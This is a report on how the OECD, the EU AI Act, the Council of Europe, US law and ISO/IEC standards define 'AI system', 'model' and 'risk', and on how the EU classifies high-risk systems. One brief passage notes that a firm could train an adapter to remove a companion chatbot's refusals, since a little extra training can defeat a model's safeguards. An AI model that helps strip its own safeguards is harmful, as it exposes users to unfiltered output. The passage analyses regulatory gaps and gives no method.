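The OECD's members defined an "AI system" in about a year, while states in Geneva took ten years to reach even a provisional description of autonomous weapons. The OECD's task was easier because its definition triggered no legal duties. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains the OECD's AI Principles, defines the term only "for the purpose of this Recommendation". Laws in Europe and the United States now repeat much of the definition's wording.

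### From a textbook to a recommendation

In May 2018 an OECD committee decided to set up an expert group on AI. The group, which wrote the definition, brought together more than fifty officials, academics, trade unionists and company employees. The OECD's list of participants includes staff from IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepMind, and two officials from the European Commission, which later borrowed from the definition. Marko Grobelnik, a Slovenian AI researcher, and Javier Juárez Mojica, a Mexican telecoms regulator, led the subgroup on "What is AI".

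The subgroup started from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig about agents, which perceive their surroundings and act on them. An agent's behaviour is a function that maps everything the agent has perceived so far to an action, and a program running on a physical device carries out that function. The OECD's experts kept this structure but renamed the parts. Sensors collect data, "operational logic" turns the data into predictions, recommendations or decisions, and actuators change something in the world.

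The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* uses credit scoring as an example. A bank's software takes in records of past loans, builds a statistical model of who repaid them, and recommends whether to grant a new one. Sensors and actuators can be people, so the software counts as an AI system even if a bank employee makes the final decision.

The experts avoided the word "intelligence". *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024) notes that AI HLEG, the European Commission's own expert group, cited the same textbook in December 2018 but wrote of systems that "display intelligent behaviour". The Carnegie Endowment (2022) describes this choice as a trade-off. Definitions that compare machines with people adapt easily to new technology, while those based on capabilities name specific technical abilities. It is easier for a regulator to check whether a program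 makes predictions than whether it behaves intelligently.

The group approved its full description in February 2019, and ministers adopted a shorter version that May.

### The 2023 revision

On 8 November 2023 the OECD changed nearly every clause.

| | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "a machine-based system that can" | "a machine-based system that" |
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
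| What it does | "make" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate" |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "that can influence physical or virtual environments" |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

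Russell, the textbook's co-author, explained these edits in a text published by the OECD. An objective is explicit if a developer programs it directly, but it can also be implicit in rules or training data. A self-driving system may follow a rule to stop at red lights without containing the underlying goal of protecting lives. A language model acquires its objectives partly from imitating human text and partly from people's ratings of its answers. Under the 2019 text, a company might have argued that such objectives were not "human-defined".

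To "infer" an output here means to compute it by passing an input through a model. For example, an image recogniser runs the pixels of a photograph through a neural network to produce a label. The explanatory memorandum that the OECD (2024) published in March extended the word to the earlier stage, when developers derive the model from data.

The OECD added "content" to the list of outputs to cover generative AI explicitly. It called this a clarification because it regards text and images as a subset of the outputs already listed. Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues, who compared the drafts of the EU's AI Act, likewise conclude that a definition with "content" among its outputs already covers generative AI. The OECD also replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are real too.

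"Adaptiveness" refers to systems that keep changing after release, such as a speech recogniser that adjusts to its owner's voice. The OECD's *What is AI?* points out that the results of a safety test at release may not hold once the system has adapted, so a developer would need assurance about every future version under all possible data. The definition mentions this property, but regulating it is left to others.

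The timing was partly political. The OECD was due to review the whole Recommendation by 2024, but its members updated the definition first, "urgently" in the OECD's own word, and revised the rest the following May. The OECD's reasons were technical accuracy and the chance to align its definition early with rules then being prepared in the EU and Japan, which could reinforce its own "foundational position". The OECD cannot bind its members to the definition, so the definition's influence depends on others choosing to use it.

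### Europe leaves the OECD wording and returns

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, kept the OECD's "human-defined objectives" and its three outputs. It added "content" more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. But it replaced "machine-based system" with "software" and required that developers had used at least one technique from a list in an annex. The list had three groups:

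- machine learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

The list was meant to narrow the definition, but almost any program uses something from the third group. Trincado Castán reports that Intel, IBM and the trade association DigitalEurope found the definition too broad, while the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and others found it too narrow. Some scholars thought the risks of AI and ordinary software were so similar that the EU should rename the law a "Software Act". Opponents of a wide scope pointed to compliance costs, for which disputed estimates range from about €5,000 to €400,000. A closed list could also miss techniques not yet invented.

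EU governments dropped the third group in December 2022. The European Parliament dropped the whole list in June 2023 and went back to "machine-based system". According to *OECD’s Revised AI Definition*, a news summary, negotiators then put off the definition until the OECD had finished its own. The table shows the main clauses in these drafts and in two texts from outside the EU.

| Text | What it covers | Objectives | Verb | "Content"? | Autonomy |
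|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US statute, 2020 | "machine-based system" | "human-defined" | "make" | No | Not mentioned |
| Commission, April 2021 | "software" built with listed techniques | "human-defined" | "generate" | Yes | Not mentioned |
| EU governments, December 2022 | "system" using machine learning or logic-based methods | "a given set" | "infers" | Yes | "elements of autonomy" |
| European Parliament, June 2023 | "machine-based system" | "explicit or implicit" | "generate" | No | The OECD's 2019 phrase |
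| AI Act, 2024 | "machine-based system" | "explicit or implicit" | "infers" | Yes | The 2019 phrase, plus "may exhibit adaptiveness" |
| Council of Europe, 2024 | "machine-based system" | "explicit or implicit" | "infers" | Yes | The OECD's 2023 sentence |

Most of what the OECD added to its definition in November 2023 had already appeared in EU drafts. The Commission's text included "content", the governments' text included "infers", and Parliament's included "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments". The British government had used "adaptivity" in a white paper that March. These dates don't prove that the OECD copied the EU, because many of the same governments took part in both discussions and may have seen unpublished drafts. Sun and colleagues call this exchange a two-way feedback loop. The OECD moved first and supplied the basic sentence, but it kept its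 lead partly by accepting others' amendments.

The final AI Act combines the OECD's 2019 and 2023 definitions. It takes the verb "infers" and the wording on objectives, outputs and environments from 2023, but describes a system as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", a 2019 phrase that the European Parliament's draft had kept. The OECD had dropped the phrase because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy rises and falls.

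The EU AI Act keeps the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" from the OECD's 2019 definition, which affects the law's scope. The Act makes autonomy a condition that a system has to meet, whereas the OECD's 2023 text mentions it in a separate sentence about how AI systems differ. Under the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition, a system must have some independence from human involvement, which excludes software that works only under full manual control. Adaptiveness is optional because the Act provides only that a system "may" show it.

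### Copies in a treaty and an American statute

The Council of Europe's drafting committee started with a different definition. Its January 2023 draft covered algorithmic systems that perform functions commonly associated with human intelligence, and it left part of the definition to each country's own law. The convention that governments adopted in May 2024 uses the OECD's new definition almost verbatim, with "may influence" in place of "can influence". Its explanatory report cites the quality of the OECD's work and the need for common terminology as reasons for this choice. More than half of the Council of Europe's members also belong to the OECD, so their governments had already agreed to the wording before the final round of talks.

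United States law still uses the OECD's earlier definition, from 2019, which Congress put into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, a law to coordinate federal work on AI. *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for lawmakers, includes essays by Custis, Walker and colleagues on this definition and three related ones. Nathan Walker, who teaches AI ethics and law at Rutgers University, counts six executive orders between 2023 and 2025, under Presidents Biden and Trump, that use the statute's definition. He wants Congress to replace it because it mentions neither generated content nor adaptiveness, and because AI agents increasingly set their own objectives.

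The statute also copies, with small cuts, three steps from the expert group's longer description, in which a system perceives its environment, abstracts what it perceives into a model, and uses the model to formulate options. The OECD's experts wrote that a system may use "machine and/or human-based inputs" and perceive "real and/or virtual environments", but the statute replaces "and/or" with "and" in both phrases. If a court read "and" as strictly as some delegations in Geneva do, it would exclude programs that perceive only virtual environments, which Congress is very unlikely to have intended. The experts also allowed people to build the model "manually", but the statute mentions only analysis "in an automated manner", which may leave out systems whose rules people wrote by hand.

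This is the clearest case of old wording remaining in use after its source changed, but it is weak evidence of lock-in. Citing a statute saves a president from writing a new definition, and no prominent attempt to amend this one has failed. American states have been free to use newer wording. Colorado's 2024 law on AI and discrimination follows the OECD's 2023 text but omits the sentence on autonomy and adaptiveness. Other countries borrowed fragments of the OECD's wording. IAPP's *International definitions of AI* includes British investment rules of 2021 that combine the OECD's "recommendations, predictions or decisions" with processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", a kind of comparison with people that the OECD had avoided.

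### The confusion between models and systems

Sun and colleagues traced most legal and standards definitions of AI systems to the OECD, and through it to Russell and Norvig. Some organisations credit the OECD explicitly. The US standards institute NIST, for example, describes its definition as "adapted from" the OECD's. Sun and colleagues reviewed official documents and screened 896 academic records, of which they kept 37. In total, they found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model". The academic search covered only papers in English, and they acknowledge that their material leans towards Europe and other OECD members. The OECD's influence may therefore be smaller in countries that write about AI in other languages.

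Their main complaint is about how the OECD used the word "model". In 2019 it meant a representation of the system's surroundings, like a driver's map. The operational logic was more like the driver, who decides where to go. In 2022 the OECD merged the two. Its new diagram put "AI model" where the operational logic had been, but the accompanying text still described the model as a representation.

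The 2024 memorandum widened "model" to include any function that turns inputs into outputs, because some systems learn which action to take without representing their surroundings. The word can now mean a representation of the system's surroundings, a function that chooses its actions, or both. Large language models made the older meaning harder to keep, since it is unclear what a chatbot's neural network represents after its developers have trained it to be helpful.

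The OECD could tolerate this ambiguity because its definition "intentionally does not address" liability. The EU cannot tolerate it in the AI Act, which sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models and providers of high-risk AI systems. The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops either of these and puts it on the market under their own name, a definition reproduced in the *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024).

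Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds an interface and everything else. For example, a recruitment firm might license a developer's language model and sell a tool that ranks job applicants. The firm writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to a database of CVs, and trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that adjusts the model for hiring. Under the proposed definitions, the instructions and database are part of the system, while the adapter is part of the model.

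The firm is clearly the provider of the tool. Hiring is on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so the firm bears the duties for high-risk systems. It has also changed the model, but that may not make it a model provider. Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that a modified model counts as new if the change used more than a third of the original training compute. An adapter needs only a tiny fraction of that. The original developer remains responsible for the model it released, and probably nobody has model duties for the altered version.

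This matters little for the hiring tool, because the system duties already cover the firm. It matters more if the same firm sells a companion chatbot, which is not on the high-risk list, and uses the adapter to remove the model's refusals. Sun and colleagues note that a little extra training can defeat a model's safeguards. In the AlienChat case, the Shanghai court could cite the developers' instructions and safety settings, which were plainly part of the application. If the developers had trained an adapter instead, the change would have been in the model.

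The proposed boundary shows what the firm altered, but Sun and colleagues accept that it does not show when an alteration creates a new model. They also classify safety filters inconsistently. Under their test, a filter with trained parameters can be part of the model, but in discussing EU law they treat filters as parts of the system.

### A regression, a benefits calculator and an agent

The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines rely mainly on the word "infers" to separate AI from simpler software. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

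Suppose a shopkeeper uses a spreadsheet to predict ice-cream sales from the temperature. The spreadsheet fits a straight line, sales = a + b × temperature, choosing the a and b that minimize the total squared error on past days. This looks like an AI system under the OECD's wording, because the program derives a model from data and its prediction influences how much she orders. The OECD's 2019 book also lists linear regression among the techniques of machine learning.

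The European Commission's guidelines are narrower. They exclude standard spreadsheet software, very simple predictors, and systems that speed up or approximate established methods such as linear or logistic regression. According to the guidelines, some of these systems can infer, but in too limited a way to count as AI systems. Trivial uses of such systems don't need an AI law, but a bank can use logistic regression to decide who gets a loan, and assessing people's creditworthiness is on the EU's high-risk list. It is unclear whether the guidelines exempt the bank, though it has good reason to argue that they do. The OECD, however, gave credit scoring with a statistical model as an example of an AI system.

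The second program calculates welfare benefits from rules that officials wrote, such as a fixed payment for a family with two children and an income below a certain level. The OECD's definition probably covers this calculator, because it accepts models that people build by hand and objectives that are implicit in rules. The calculator is probably outside the AI Act, whose preamble excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people. But the guidelines do count expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge that specialists have encoded, so a sufficiently elaborate benefits program could fall under the Act, and its developers would struggle to tell when it did.

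Simple programs can still do serious harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, and it wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. The arithmetic was very simple, and the software would probably not have counted as AI under the Commission's guidelines.

An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, meets every version of the definition. Even the American wording, "human-defined objectives", should not exclude agents, because a user's request is such an objective. Walker's concern about agents that set their own goals is still reasonable. Sun and colleagues class agents as systems because an agent combines a model with components such as memory, planning and tools.

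The OECD definition leaves open whether the tools an AI agent uses are part of the AI system. If an AI travel agent calls on another company's booking program, which also uses AI, and buys the wrong ticket, there could be one AI system or two. The agent easily meets the definition, but the definition gives little help in deciding where the agent ends, which a court would need to know.

### Common wording and its critics

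Firms that trade across borders benefit from shared wording, and the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, has recommended the OECD definition to legislators. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, writes in her essay for Custis and colleagues that she knows of no industry practitioners who use it. These accounts are compatible because a company's lobbyists may want a predictable legal term even if its engineers don't need one.

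Mitchell thinks the 2023 revision made the definition worse. She finds "implicit objectives" obscure and objects that "infers" suggests a machine that thinks. She thinks removing "human-defined" hides the people who build AI, and she objects that the definition leaves out training data, which developers often take from people at the expense of their rights. She also argues that the definition is both too broad and too narrow. A traditional weather forecast, which solves physics equations from sensor readings, would count as AI. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, would not, because it did not infer.

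The OECD describes Deep Blue, the 1990s chess computer, as an AI system that reasons about future moves, whereas Mitchell reads the definition as excluding it. If inference means computing an output through any model, the definition covers Deep Blue, but it also covers weather forecasting. The OECD can answer Mitchell's charge that the definition is too narrow only by conceding that it is very broad. The Commission's guidelines take her reading further, giving a chess program that searches ahead with hand-written rules as an example of software outside the Act. Lawmakers who copied the same sentence to achieve common rules can therefore still disagree about whether it covers Deep Blue.

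Her point about training data is less serious. A definition has to identify the regulated product, and other articles can cover its data, as they do in the AI Act for high-risk systems. The complaint about "implicit objectives" is harder to dismiss because, although the OECD explains the phrase well, it does so in a separate memorandum that a judge applying a national law may never read.

In *What's in a Name?*, Renda and Engler (2023) favoured a broad definition for the EU, with an AI Office to tailor the law to particular sectors and uses. The Act broadly follows this design. A spam filter is an AI system, but the Act attaches almost no duties to it, because the heavy duties depend on narrower terms such as "high-risk". The OECD also expects lawmakers to add their own criteria. The general definition hardly affects which duties apply to the most capable models, because none of them could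 plausibly fall outside it.

The definition matters much more for simple software. The AI Act's bans apply only to AI systems, so a public authority that scored citizens by fixed rules might escape the ban on social scoring. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026), the handbook in which Mitchell and Walker write, assumes that there is no single correct definition. It describes a different approach, the "automated decision system", which sets a law's scope by the part a program plays in decisions. Canada's rules for its federal government work this way and cover any technology that assists or replaces a human decision-maker's judgement. If the government used a loan regression or a benefits calculator, the rules would cover it without any argument about inference. But an agent that writes malicious code may not be helping anyone with a decision, so a law with only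 the Canadian test could miss it.

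## The ISO vocabulary and European AI standards

ISO and IEC published a definition of an AI system in July 2022, between the OECD's two versions. It is one of more than a hundred entries in ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary that nobody has to use. But the people who write detailed AI standards use its terms, and companies may rely on those standards to show that they comply with the law.

### How the committee wrote it

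SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, first met in Beijing in April 2018. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), its parent committee, records that members had a first working draft of the vocabulary by that October. In April 2019, a month before ministers adopted the OECD's text, the working group replaced five definitions of "artificial intelligence" with a single new one. Wei Wei, an expert from Germany, edited the document. National standards bodies comment on drafts and then vote. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, so one country can't block a definition the way it could in Geneva.

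ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines an AI system as an "engineered system" that works towards "human-defined objectives", a phrase that also appears in the OECD's 2019 text. Its outputs may include forecasts, decisions, recommendations and content. The ISO list of outputs included "content" sixteen months before the OECD's did. The ISO definition doesn't require the system to make inferences, so it covers even a benefits calculator that applies fixed rules. Custis suggests that "engineered" may also cover the people who work as part of a system, while the OECD's term "machine-based" may not.

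The bigger difference is that the OECD wrote that AI systems have varying levels of "autonomy", while a note in the ISO vocabulary uses "automation". Under ISO's terms, a system is autonomous only if it can change "its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. A program that ranks job applicants with no human help is automated but not autonomous. ISO's requirement for autonomy is nearly as strict as the one in Britain's 2011 doctrine note on weapons.

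An engineer trained on the ISO vocabulary and a lawyer trained on the AI Act can easily misunderstand each other, because the two texts use autonomy in different senses. If a court read the Act's autonomy condition in the ISO sense, hardly any product on sale would be an AI system, though no court is likely to do that.

### From voluntary standard to legal presumption

After SC 42 published the vocabulary, its adoption in Europe was up to CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, whose members are the national bodies of 34 countries. SIST's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2026), the Slovenian edition, shows that they approved the text in June 2023 "without any modification". Each national body, including those of Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye, which are outside the EU, then had until December to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standard.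 Companies' use of the standard remained voluntary.

A standard gains legal effect only if the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards that cover particular requirements of the AI Act, and their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts them. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, officials check that each published standard accurately reflects the Act before they add the reference.

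With that reference, companies that follow the standard get a "presumption of conformity", meaning they are legally presumed to comply unless regulators can show otherwise. A company may choose another method, but it then has to demonstrate that the method is good enough, so most will prefer the standard.

ISO/IEC 22989 is a vocabulary and contains no requirements to comply with, so a reference to it alone would achieve little. Its influence comes through other standards that use its terms. If a harmonised standard (one with a reference in the Official Journal) required new tests whenever a system's "performance" fell, the definition of performance would determine when a company had to test. ISO/IEC 22989 defines performance as a "measurable result", while the AI Act defines it as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose.

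In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and that the public interest in reading them outweighs the publishers' interest in selling them. SC 42 had already supported a request in 2023 to make its vocabulary free.

### The trade rule

World Trade Organization rules add pressure from outside Europe to use international standards. Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to use relevant international standards "as a basis for" technical regulations, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as protecting health or safety. A regulation that follows the international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

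The best-known case under this rule was about the definition of "sardines". The EU let sellers use the name for only one species, common in European waters. Peru sold a related Pacific species, and an international food standard allowed sellers to call it sardines if they added the name of a country, a region or the species. Peru complained, and in 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body held that the EU rule contradicted the standard and so could not be "based on" it. The judges also decided that the complaining country must prove that the international standard would have served the regulator's purpose.

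A country that objected to the AI Act would find this harder than Peru did. The agreement covers goods, and much AI reaches users as an online service. The EU did notify its draft Act to the WTO's committee on technical barriers, so it evidently expected the agreement to matter for at least some products. If a challenger argued that Europe should have used ISO's vocabulary for risk, the EU could reply that this vocabulary doesn't serve the Act's purpose of protecting people. This reply would be strong because ISO's risk management vocabulary and the AI Act use "risk" in different senses.

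### Two meanings of "risk"

ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are those of the organisation using the guide, and the effect can be good or bad. SC 42's guide to managing AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, applies ISO 31000 to AI. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and it addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

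Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. Each year the tool assesses 10,000 qualified people with a CV gap from caring for a child or parent. It wrongly places 8% of them below the cut-off for an interview, compared with 3% of other qualified applicants. About 500 carers miss an interview each year because of this flaw.

The company uses ISO 31000 and lists its objectives as growth, satisfied customers and no large legal bills. It expects one lawsuit every ten years, costing €1 million, or an average of €100,000 a year. Fixing the flaw would cost €400,000 a year, while insurance would cost €120,000. The company buys the insurance, records the decision and reviews it annually. ISO 31000 lists sharing a risk through insurance among the possible treatments, so the company has followed the guide.

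Under the AI Act's definition, the risk is unchanged. With insurance, the probability of harm to a carer is still five percentage points too high, and an unfair rejection is as serious as before. The company would be unable to tell regulators how it had reduced the risk to applicants. Conversely, a perfectly fair tool that no employer wanted to buy would be a major risk for the company under ISO 31000 but no risk under the Act.

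Unlike the Act, the ISO definition leaves the choice of objectives to the company. A company may choose equal treatment as one of them, in which case the ISO 31000 procedure would have exposed the 500 lost interviews. SC 42 has also given more attention to the people AI affects. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists ISO/IEC 42005, a guide to assessing how AI systems affect individuals and society, among that year's publications.

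Both meanings come from ISO. Its guide for people who write safety standards has long defined risk by the probability and severity of harm, and medical device makers use that definition. The wording about objectives dates from 2009 and came from specialists in running organisations. SC 42 formed a link with ISO's risk management committee in 2018 and followed its approach.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not define risk. In February 2023, SC 42 published its AI risk guide, the first standard on AI risk. That June, the European Parliament instead added a definition very close to the older one in ISO's safety guide, which already fitted the EU's product laws.

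### What the European committee wrote instead

JTC 21 had adopted SC 42's vocabulary, but it wrote a new risk standard instead of adopting SC 42's risk guide. It circulated the draft in May 2026 as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The introduction bases the concept of risk on the probability and severity of harm, and the draft is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". JTC 21 took the definition of "risk management" from an ISO guide on medical devices and confined ISO 31000 to an informative annex, which imposes no requirements.

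Under this draft, the hiring company would have to set criteria in advance for how much risk to applicants is acceptable, apply risk controls in a set order of priority, and test whether they worked. Yet the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A company that set a high limit could still claim to have followed the procedure, although it would need objective criteria to defend the limit. An annex covers how to set such criteria for fundamental rights, where severity is harder to judge than for an injury such as a broken arm.

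The same draft takes its definition of an AI system from the AI Act, although JTC 21 had made ISO's definition a European standard three years earlier. The drafters changed "may exhibit adaptiveness" to "can exhibit", probably because standards writers reserve "may" for permission. For "performance", they used the Act's definition but added a note that matches one in ISO/IEC 22989 word for word. They seem to follow the law where it defines a term and borrow from existing standards elsewhere.

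JTC 21 also wrote its own quality management standard, EN 18286, even though SC 42 already had a standard on AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001. The table draws on the draft risk standard, a July 2026 data sheet from the Luxembourg government (Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization*), and CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for *prEN 18229-1*. "prEN" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
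|---|---|---|
| EN ISO/IEC 22989 | Vocabulary | Adopted unchanged in 2023 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in summer 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Out for comment from May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Out for comment from May 2026; publication planned for May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | Transparency; human oversight | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development in July 2026 |
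| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias; datasets | In development in July 2026 |

It is unclear whether EN 18286 gives companies a legal presumption yet. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* describes it as a harmonised standard that entered into force on 14 October 2026. A catalogue entry for CEN's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), made after the approval stage closed in June, lists it as "Not Harmonized". The Commission may have acted in between, but a company should check for the reference in the Official Journal before relying on the standard.

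CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure because the drafts were so late. Normally, national bodies comment on a draft in a public enquiry and later hold a formal vote on the revised text. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) explains that the most delayed AI standards can skip the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive. JTC 21 will then deal with the comments in the next version. The law firm CMS adds that a smaller group would finish the most delayed drafts, and that several JTC 21 members warned that this could undermine consensus. Companies may therefore have to work with a badly worded definition until the second edition, even if a national body spotted the fault during the enquiry.

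### Updating the vocabulary for generative AI and agents

SC 42 is amending ISO/IEC 22989 to cover generative AI. National bodies voted on a draft between August and November 2025. The draft, reproduced by SIST (2025), adds terms including "large language model", "prompt" and "foundation model". It defines a foundation model as a model that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks. It also describes AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems' use and outcomes match human values and expectations.

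The draft defines an "AI model" as a "model" used in an AI system, and the existing vocabulary defines "model" as a representation of something. Sun and colleagues complain that most definitions of AI models are derivative in this way. The draft's definition would not help a regulator decide whether a fine-tuned chatbot was a new model.

The draft amendment does not change ISO's definition of an AI system, which still refers to "human-defined objectives", a phrase the OECD dropped in 2023. It also keeps the existing definition of an "AI agent" as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. That definition is broad enough to cover both today's agents and a thermostat.

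A resolution by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) allowed three years for the amendment and set its publication for 26 October 2026. The European version is planned for March 2027, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025). German standards officials list a second amendment, begun in October 2025, but the entry for DIN's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* does not include its subject.

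SC 42's plans for agents are modest. Under the committee's 2025 business plan, the data group would work on data management for agents within a year, and the applications group would look for possible agent projects within three. Another group put a "potential AGI related topic" more than five years away. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle a broad range of tasks, and ISO/IEC 22989 has defined it since 2022. Companies already use agents for work that takes skilled people a day or more, so others will probably settle the terms for agents before SC 42 finishes its work.

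### Who holds the pen

By September 2025, SC 42 had 49 participating countries, 26 observers and more than 800 experts. The committee counts a third of its member countries as developing nations. Its leadership is concentrated in fewer countries. Of the 19 posts whose holders are named in the business plan, the United States and Ireland have four each, Japan three, Britain two, and China and South Africa one each. ISO lists the American standards body ANSI as the secretariat. The chair, Wael William Diab, is also American. He has led SC 42 since it began and will stay until the end of 2027.

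Chairs and secretariats run the process, but project editors handle the text. In October 2020, while both the vocabulary and the AI risk guide were in preparation, SC 42 reappointed editors for eleven projects. Britons edited four, French and German experts two each, and experts from India, Japan and China one each. None of the editors was American. Europeans therefore had the largest share of the drafting, but the evidence doesn't suggest that one country wrote SC 42's definitions.

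Company influence is harder to measure because the business plan lists officers by country and not by employer. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory estimated in January 2025 that about 55% of the members of JTC 21, the European committee, worked for companies or consultancies. At the time, a complainant was questioning the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21, according to a European Ombudsman case file. Standards work is unpaid and slow, which favours people whose employers will pay for their time. But a high company share doesn't prove that companies got the wording they wanted. JTC 21 rejected the definition of risk that would have let firms put their own objectives first.

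Supporters of technical committees argue that these committees can correct mistakes that diplomats have to accept. Committee members know the technology, editors work through written comments, and no single country has a veto. SC 42 did reduce five definitions to one within a year of its first meeting, and it issued a corrected version of the vocabulary in December 2025.

The record on the main definition is less encouraging. OECD governments dropped "human-defined objectives" within about four years of adopting it. SC 42 still had the phrase in its vocabulary three years after that, and its amendment adds new terms but leaves the phrase in place. JTC 21 corrected the meaning of risk, but only after the European Parliament had written a different one into law. A standard that kept the ISO 31000 meaning would have had little chance of being cited in the Official Journal. SC 42 faces no such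 test, because ISO can publish its vocabulary whether or not it matches any law.

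## "High-risk" AI in European law and its copies

The EU's AI Act imposes heavy duties only for AI systems it classes as "high-risk". The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. Most other AI systems face light transparency rules or none. The European Commission applied the term to AI in 2020, but both the term and the method come from older laws.

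### Data protection, product safety and the German pyramid

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 requires an organisation to assess the consequences before it processes personal data in a way "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights. The organisation itself judges whether the risk is high, case by case, from the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. If it can't reduce the risk, it must consult the regulator.

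Product safety law relies more on classes and lists. EU law sorts medical devices into four classes, and an outside body has to check devices in the higher classes. The class depends largely on the device's "intended purpose", meaning the use the manufacturer describes on the label and in the instructions and sales materials. The AI Act repeats much of that definition, with "provider" in place of "manufacturer".

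In October 2019 Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that advised the federal government, proposed a five-level risk pyramid for algorithmic systems. A system's level depended on how likely and severe its potential harm was, taking into account the people and organisations around the software. The bottom level needed no special rules. The third could require approval before use, the fourth continuous supervision, and the fifth a ban.

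The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 divided AI applications into only two risk levels. An application was high-risk if significant risks were likely both in its sector, such as healthcare or transport, and from its particular use. A hospital's appointment software would meet the first condition but normally not the second. Recruitment and remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, would count as high-risk in any sector. Germany's government replied that two levels were too few.

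### The list and its exemption

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 replaced the two-part test with two routes into the category, and the final Act keeps both. Under the first route, a system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by certain EU safety laws and needs a third-party check. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes such a system as inheriting its status from the product.

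The second route is a list of uses in Annex III. It covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Under the proposal, any system intended for a listed use was automatically high-risk, even if it played a trivial part in the decision.

Both the EU's governments and the European Parliament wanted to soften this. In December 2022 the governments proposed to leave out systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The Parliament's version of June 2023 required a significant risk of harm and let authorities object when a provider claimed there was none. The final Act, in Article 6(3), exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk and does at least one of the following:

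- performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing a human assessment;
- prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. For other systems, the provider decides whether the exemption applies, writes down the reasons and registers the system in an EU database. Authorities can check the reasoning later, but the provider doesn't need their approval first.

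### Judging a system by its intended use

Under both routes, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) distinguish this purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside it. The Act requires providers to plan for foreseeable misuse only if their system is already classified as high-risk for some other reason.

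Legislators also judged the risks of whole groups of systems in advance when they wrote the list. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) calls this an "abstract risk assessment" and points out that somebody still has to quantify the risks later. The Commission must do so when it updates Annex III, and so must companies when they classify their own systems. The Commission can add uses to the list without a new law, although the Parliament or the governments can object.

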